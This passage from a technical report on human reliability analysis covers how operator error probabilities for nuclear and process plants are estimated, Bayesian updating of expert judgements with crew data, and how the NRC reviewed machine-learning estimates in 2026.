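For a hard task, a few trials can be enough. If seven crews attempt it and all of them fail, an analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is above 0.65. But such situations are rare and usually fall outside standard training, so automatic recording will not capture them and researchers have to stage them. For an easy task, training may supply plenty of trials, but the analyst has to decide whether the recorded situations are similar enough to the one in the risk model, which requires a theory of what makes two tasks alike. An analyst who sorts tasks into types, identifies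 how each goes wrong and applies the rates to a new scenario is using an HRA method. Bye therefore expected that even SACADA's results would need a method to adapt them to a risk model.

Later work supports this conclusion. EMBRACE and Levine's networks start from counted errors but still depend on judged weights or values from older methods. KRAIL's language model speeds up the transfer but does not eliminate the need for it.

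However, the argument shows only that applying the data to a new scenario requires some rule, not that experts have to supply it. Researchers could fit a rule to the data instead. To test it, they could withhold a whole scenario, predict its error rates from the other scenarios, and compare the predictions with the observed rates. The digital HuREX collection averages about 2,200 tasks for each of its 20 scenarios, which is enough to test rates for the more error-prone tasks.

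The same test is very weak for a complete failure event such as feed and bleed, which has ten APR1400 sessions. All ten crews would succeed 82 percent of the time if the true failure probability were 0.02, and 35 percent of the time if it were 0.1. Ten successes would therefore do little to distinguish a good transfer rule from one that is wrong by a factor of five.

### Hollnagel's objection to error rates

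Some critics reject the idea of an error probability. Hollnagel (2005), in *Human Reliability Assessment in Context*, argued that HRA takes for granted that "human error" is meaningful and belongs to individual actions. HRA inherited this premise from risk assessment, in which engineers divide a plant into components and give each a failure rate. According to Hollnagel, analysts cannot divide human work in the same way. Accident studies suggest that actions fail because of their context, so analysts should study how the context varies.

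In the tank log, for example, the rate is 0.015 during alarm floods and 0.00056 at other times, so the average of 0.002 describes neither. If the share of alarms that came in floods rose from 10 to 20 percent, the average would rise to 0.0034 even though the operators had not changed.

Major accidents show a similar pattern. In *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 1982 crash of an Air Florida jet in Washington. In each case, the system was in an unfamiliar state that the people operating it did not understand, and they disregarded evidence that contradicted what they believed about it. No one could have foreseen those conditions from an error rate measured in normal operation.

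Risk modellers reply that the rates they use depend on context. Bye describes HRA as an analysis of how the situation sets people up to succeed or fail, and proposes replacing "human error" with "human success" partly to make this clear. The probability in a risk model is conditional on the scenario, which an analyst can divide further, as ATHEANA does with its error-forcing contexts. The field had partly accepted the criticism well before 2005. Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, listed context among the matters the field had still to deal with, and Moura, Beer and colleagues, in *Human error analysis*, observe that the designers of ATHEANA and CREAM made context the fundamental element.

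This reply answers the claim that error probabilities are meaningless, because a late-response rate of 0.015 during floods has a clear meaning and a plant can test it. The reply is weaker for contexts that nobody has thought of, because an analyst can't assign them a probability.

Because of such limits, French, Bedford and colleagues (2011), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, support using HRA to find and roughly rank weaknesses while a system is being improved, but consider it too poor to supply the failure probabilities that regulators rely on for licensing. One of their reasons is that safety barriers may not fail independently. Seven barriers that each fail 1 time in 10 have a combined failure probability of 1 in 10 million only if they are independent, and stress or a deadline can weaken several at once. But regulators still have to decide whether to license a plant, and an estimate with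 a range wide enough to reflect its uncertainty is better than leaving a human failure out of the risk model, which in effect gives it a probability of zero.

### Updating a judged value with counts

Analysts can use Bayes' theorem to combine a judgement with a count instead of choosing between them. Levine's weight of 120 observations for an expert estimate was one example. Analysts usually express the judgement as a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), as if the experts had already seen *a* errors and *b* successes. They then add the observed errors to *a* and the observed successes to *b*.

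Suppose experts judge that a crew fails a task with a mean probability of 0.01, and the analyst treats this judgement as worth 50 opportunities. The distribution is Beta(0.5, 49.5), since 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01. If crews then perform the task 300 times without an error, the mean becomes

0.5 ÷ 350 = 0.0014.

If the operators make 3 errors in 300 opportunities, the estimated error probability stays at 0.01 (3.5 ÷ 350), but it is much less uncertain. Before the data, the central 90 percent of the distribution ran from 0.00004 to 0.038, a factor of almost 1,000. It now runs from 0.003 to 0.02.

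The weight of 50 is an assumption, and the result can depend heavily on it:

| Weight of the judged 0.01 | After 0 errors in 300 | After 3 in 300 | After 9 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 opportunities | 0.00016 | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| 50 opportunities | 0.0014 | 0.01 | 0.027 |
| 500 opportunities | 0.0063 | 0.01 | 0.018 |

The choice matters most when crews make no errors, which is common for the reliable tasks in a risk model. The estimates in the first column vary by a factor of 38. With 9 errors, the estimates differ by less than a factor of two.

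### Setting the weight

One way to set the weight is to ask the experts for a range. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) describes this approach for a medical diagnosis program. Doctors had put the frequency of a symptom at 30 to 40 percent, and the researchers treated the range as one standard error on either side of 35 percent. The weight, *n*, then follows from

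√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ *n*) = 0.05,

which gives about 91 imaginary patients.

By the same reasoning, the weight of a THERP value depends on its error factor. A beta distribution with the same mean and spread as a table value of 0.01 with an error factor of 3 carries as much weight as about 140 observed opportunities for error. With an error factor of 10, it carries only as much as about 5. An analyst therefore needs the error factor as well as the table value to update the estimate.

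This works only if the experts' ranges are realistic, and experts are often overconfident. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that badly calibrated starting distributions compromise the updated result. As an alternative, it discusses showing the experts the new data and asking them again. The experts may notice that some of the data do not apply, which a formula cannot do. They may also dismiss data that contradict their estimates, and the analyst may be unable to tell which has happened.

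An analyst should also compare the judgement with the data before combining them. Suppose experts judge the probability of an error to be 0.001, the analyst gives that judgement the weight of 1,000 observed opportunities, and crews then make 6 errors in 300 opportunities. The combined estimate is (1 + 6) ÷ (1,000 + 300) = 0.0054, but the observed rate is 0.02. If the experts' distribution were right, six or more errors would occur in only about one in 7,000 such samples. Either the experts misjudged the task or the crews were doing a different one, and the analyst needs to find out which before using any estimate in the model.

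### Allowing for data from somewhere else

The 300 trials may come from a simulator, another plant or a similar task, in which case analysts commonly count each trial as a fraction of an opportunity. If each counts as one-fifth, the 300 faultless trials become 60, and the original estimate of 0.01 falls to 0.5 ÷ 110 = 0.0045 instead of 0.0014.

Discounting is suitable when the data might be off in either direction. It gives the wrong answer when the analyst knows the direction. Suppose crews fail three times as often in the plant as in the simulator, where they expect trouble. The 300 simulator trials then carry about as much information as 100 opportunities in the plant, but all the errors still count. With 3 errors, the estimate is

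3.5 ÷ 150 = 0.023.

Counting each trial as one-third would also have reduced the 3 errors to 1, giving 1.5 ÷ 150 = 0.01. Both treatments give 0.0033 when there are no errors, so an analyst who tries them only on trials without errors will not notice the difference.

Computer simulations should get even less weight unless someone has checked them against real events. In *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026) simulated the cracking and maintenance of a pipe coupling to estimate how often two emergency generators fail together. The simulated value was 0.0023, compared with an industry value of 0.0138. They weighted each value by the number of recorded failures it represented, 1 for the simulation and 51 for the industry value, and obtained 0.0136, less than 2 percent below the industry value. The simulation was more useful for showing that the uncertainty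 came mainly from the probability that technicians repair the coupling imperfectly.

### Bayesian estimates for advanced reactors

Designers of small and highly automated reactors have hardly any operating records. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, found only eight publications from 2020 to 2025 that quantified human error for microreactors. Just one applied a formal HRA method, SPAR-H, and it used the nominal probabilities without adjusting them for conditions.

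Radziszewski and Sakurahara asked how much uncertainty such a shortage of data adds to an IDHEAS-ECA estimate. They built a simplified model with two base error probabilities and two weights for adverse conditions, and fitted it to 21 invented records that resembled the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA collection. As in the real collection, harsher conditions had fewer records. Before fitting the model, they treated all weights from 1 to 5 as equally likely, and did the same for all base probabilities from 0 to 1, except that harsher conditions had to have higher base probabilities.

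In three test cases, the 95th percentile of the error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. The study reports that this ratio can reach 5 to 10 for conditions with fewer than three records. It describes the lower range as comparable to the error factors of other inputs to a risk assessment. That comparison is too cautious, because an error factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, not to the 5th. A lognormal value with an error factor of 3 has a 95th percentile nine times its 5th, so even the sparse cases are about as certain as an ordinary THERP entry.

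Such precision is surprising for conditions with almost no data, and much of it comes from the assumptions. A weight with no records keeps its starting range of 1 to 5, in which the 95th percentile is only four times the 5th. The analysis also assumes that the form of the model is right and that the records apply to the new reactor, although IDHEAS-DATA comes mainly from conventional ones. The ratios therefore measure the shortage of data but not the risk of using the wrong data. Radziszewski and Sakurahara call the results preliminary and are repeating the analysis with the real collection. Their method can already help with planning by identifying the conditions for which more records would reduce the uncertainty most.

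### Choosing by type of task

The best source for a probability depends on how often people do the task and whether anyone records it:

| Task | Example | Main source of the probability | Role of the other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and logged | Stopping a transfer after a high-level tank alarm | Fitted to the plant's log and tested on crews left out of the fit | Experts define failure, check apparent errors and cover conditions missing from the log |
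| Trained but rare | Starting feed and bleed after an obvious loss of all feedwater | Judged value updated with simulator counts | Counts correct the judgement in proportion to their number and relevance |
| Never observed | Starting feed and bleed when a faulty gauge shows feedwater flowing | Structured judgement about the context and the response | Records supply parts of the estimate, such as how often gauges stick |

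The number of recorded opportunities for error determines when a task can move up the table. A judgement given the same weight as 50 opportunities has a tenth of the total weight once the plant has recorded 450 real ones. A busy process plant could log that many tank alarms in a year or so, while six reactor crews that each rehearse a task once a year would need 75 years.

For the case in the last row, a plant should not rely on the exact number. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and that would change a decision, adding a second, independent gauge is usually better than refining the estimate. Staging the scenario for a few crews is also worthwhile, because the plant learns a lot if several of them fail.

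### What a reviewer should ask for

The NRC intended its 2006 evaluation as a basis for review questions rather than as acceptance criteria, and advised matching the method to the decision. For example, a method that treats lack of time as the only cause of failure cannot support an application that depends on why people fail. The same principle applies to fitted values, since a model of alarm rates can't support a claim about better training. For an estimate that uses recorded data, a reviewer should ask for:

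- the definition of failure, with its time limit and the rules for excluding opportunities
- the numbers of errors and opportunities for each crew, not only the overall rate
- the judged value before updating, its weight in opportunities, and the result with a weight ten times lower and ten times higher
- the reasons for treating data from a simulator or another plant as relevant, and the direction of any likely bias
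- a test on crews, plants or scenarios that the analyst withheld from the model
- a list of changes to equipment, staffing, training or software since the data were collected, and a date for refitting the model
- the effect on the plant's total risk if the probability is at the top of its range.

The last item can save much of the other work, because the reviewer has little reason to argue about the middle of the range if the decision would be the same at the top. For machine learning, Homiack adds explainability, security and data drift, which is a gradual change in incoming data that makes an old model less accurate.

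### What regulators said about machine learning in 2026

Error probabilities may soon matter more in American licensing. In March 2026 the NRC issued its final Part 53 rule, a licensing framework for reactors of any type. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), the rule lets designers use risk analyses to determine safety requirements. An operator's failure probability could then influence what a designer has to build.

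The NRC has not written separate rules for AI, which it has called "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026 (NRC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). A staff review published in October 2024 examined the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC still describes the framework as generally sufficient, though some areas may need clearer guidance. Nuclear Engineering International lists safety-related software, training and human factors engineering among the gaps. An NRC official quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) said the harder part was verifying that an AI system is explainable and interpretable enough to meet the existing standards.

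That could be an obstacle for flexible models. A reviewer can recalculate a logistic regression with two predictors by hand, but would need other evidence to trust an error probability of 0.002 from a neural network. Bui and colleagues describe limited trust in AI-based automation among regulators, operators and managers as a central challenge that can delay licensing.

Regulators have been more willing to use machine learning to sort information. The NRC is developing a framework with French and German partners for language-processing tools that classify and analyse event reports, while keeping expert judgement "firmly in the loop". The NRC's classifier of human-performance events also leaves room for that judgement, since staff still read every report it selects. The NRC's overview of its AI work sets no specific test for an error probability from a machine-learning model, so a plant that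 submits such a probability should expect reviewers to examine it as they would any other HRA result.
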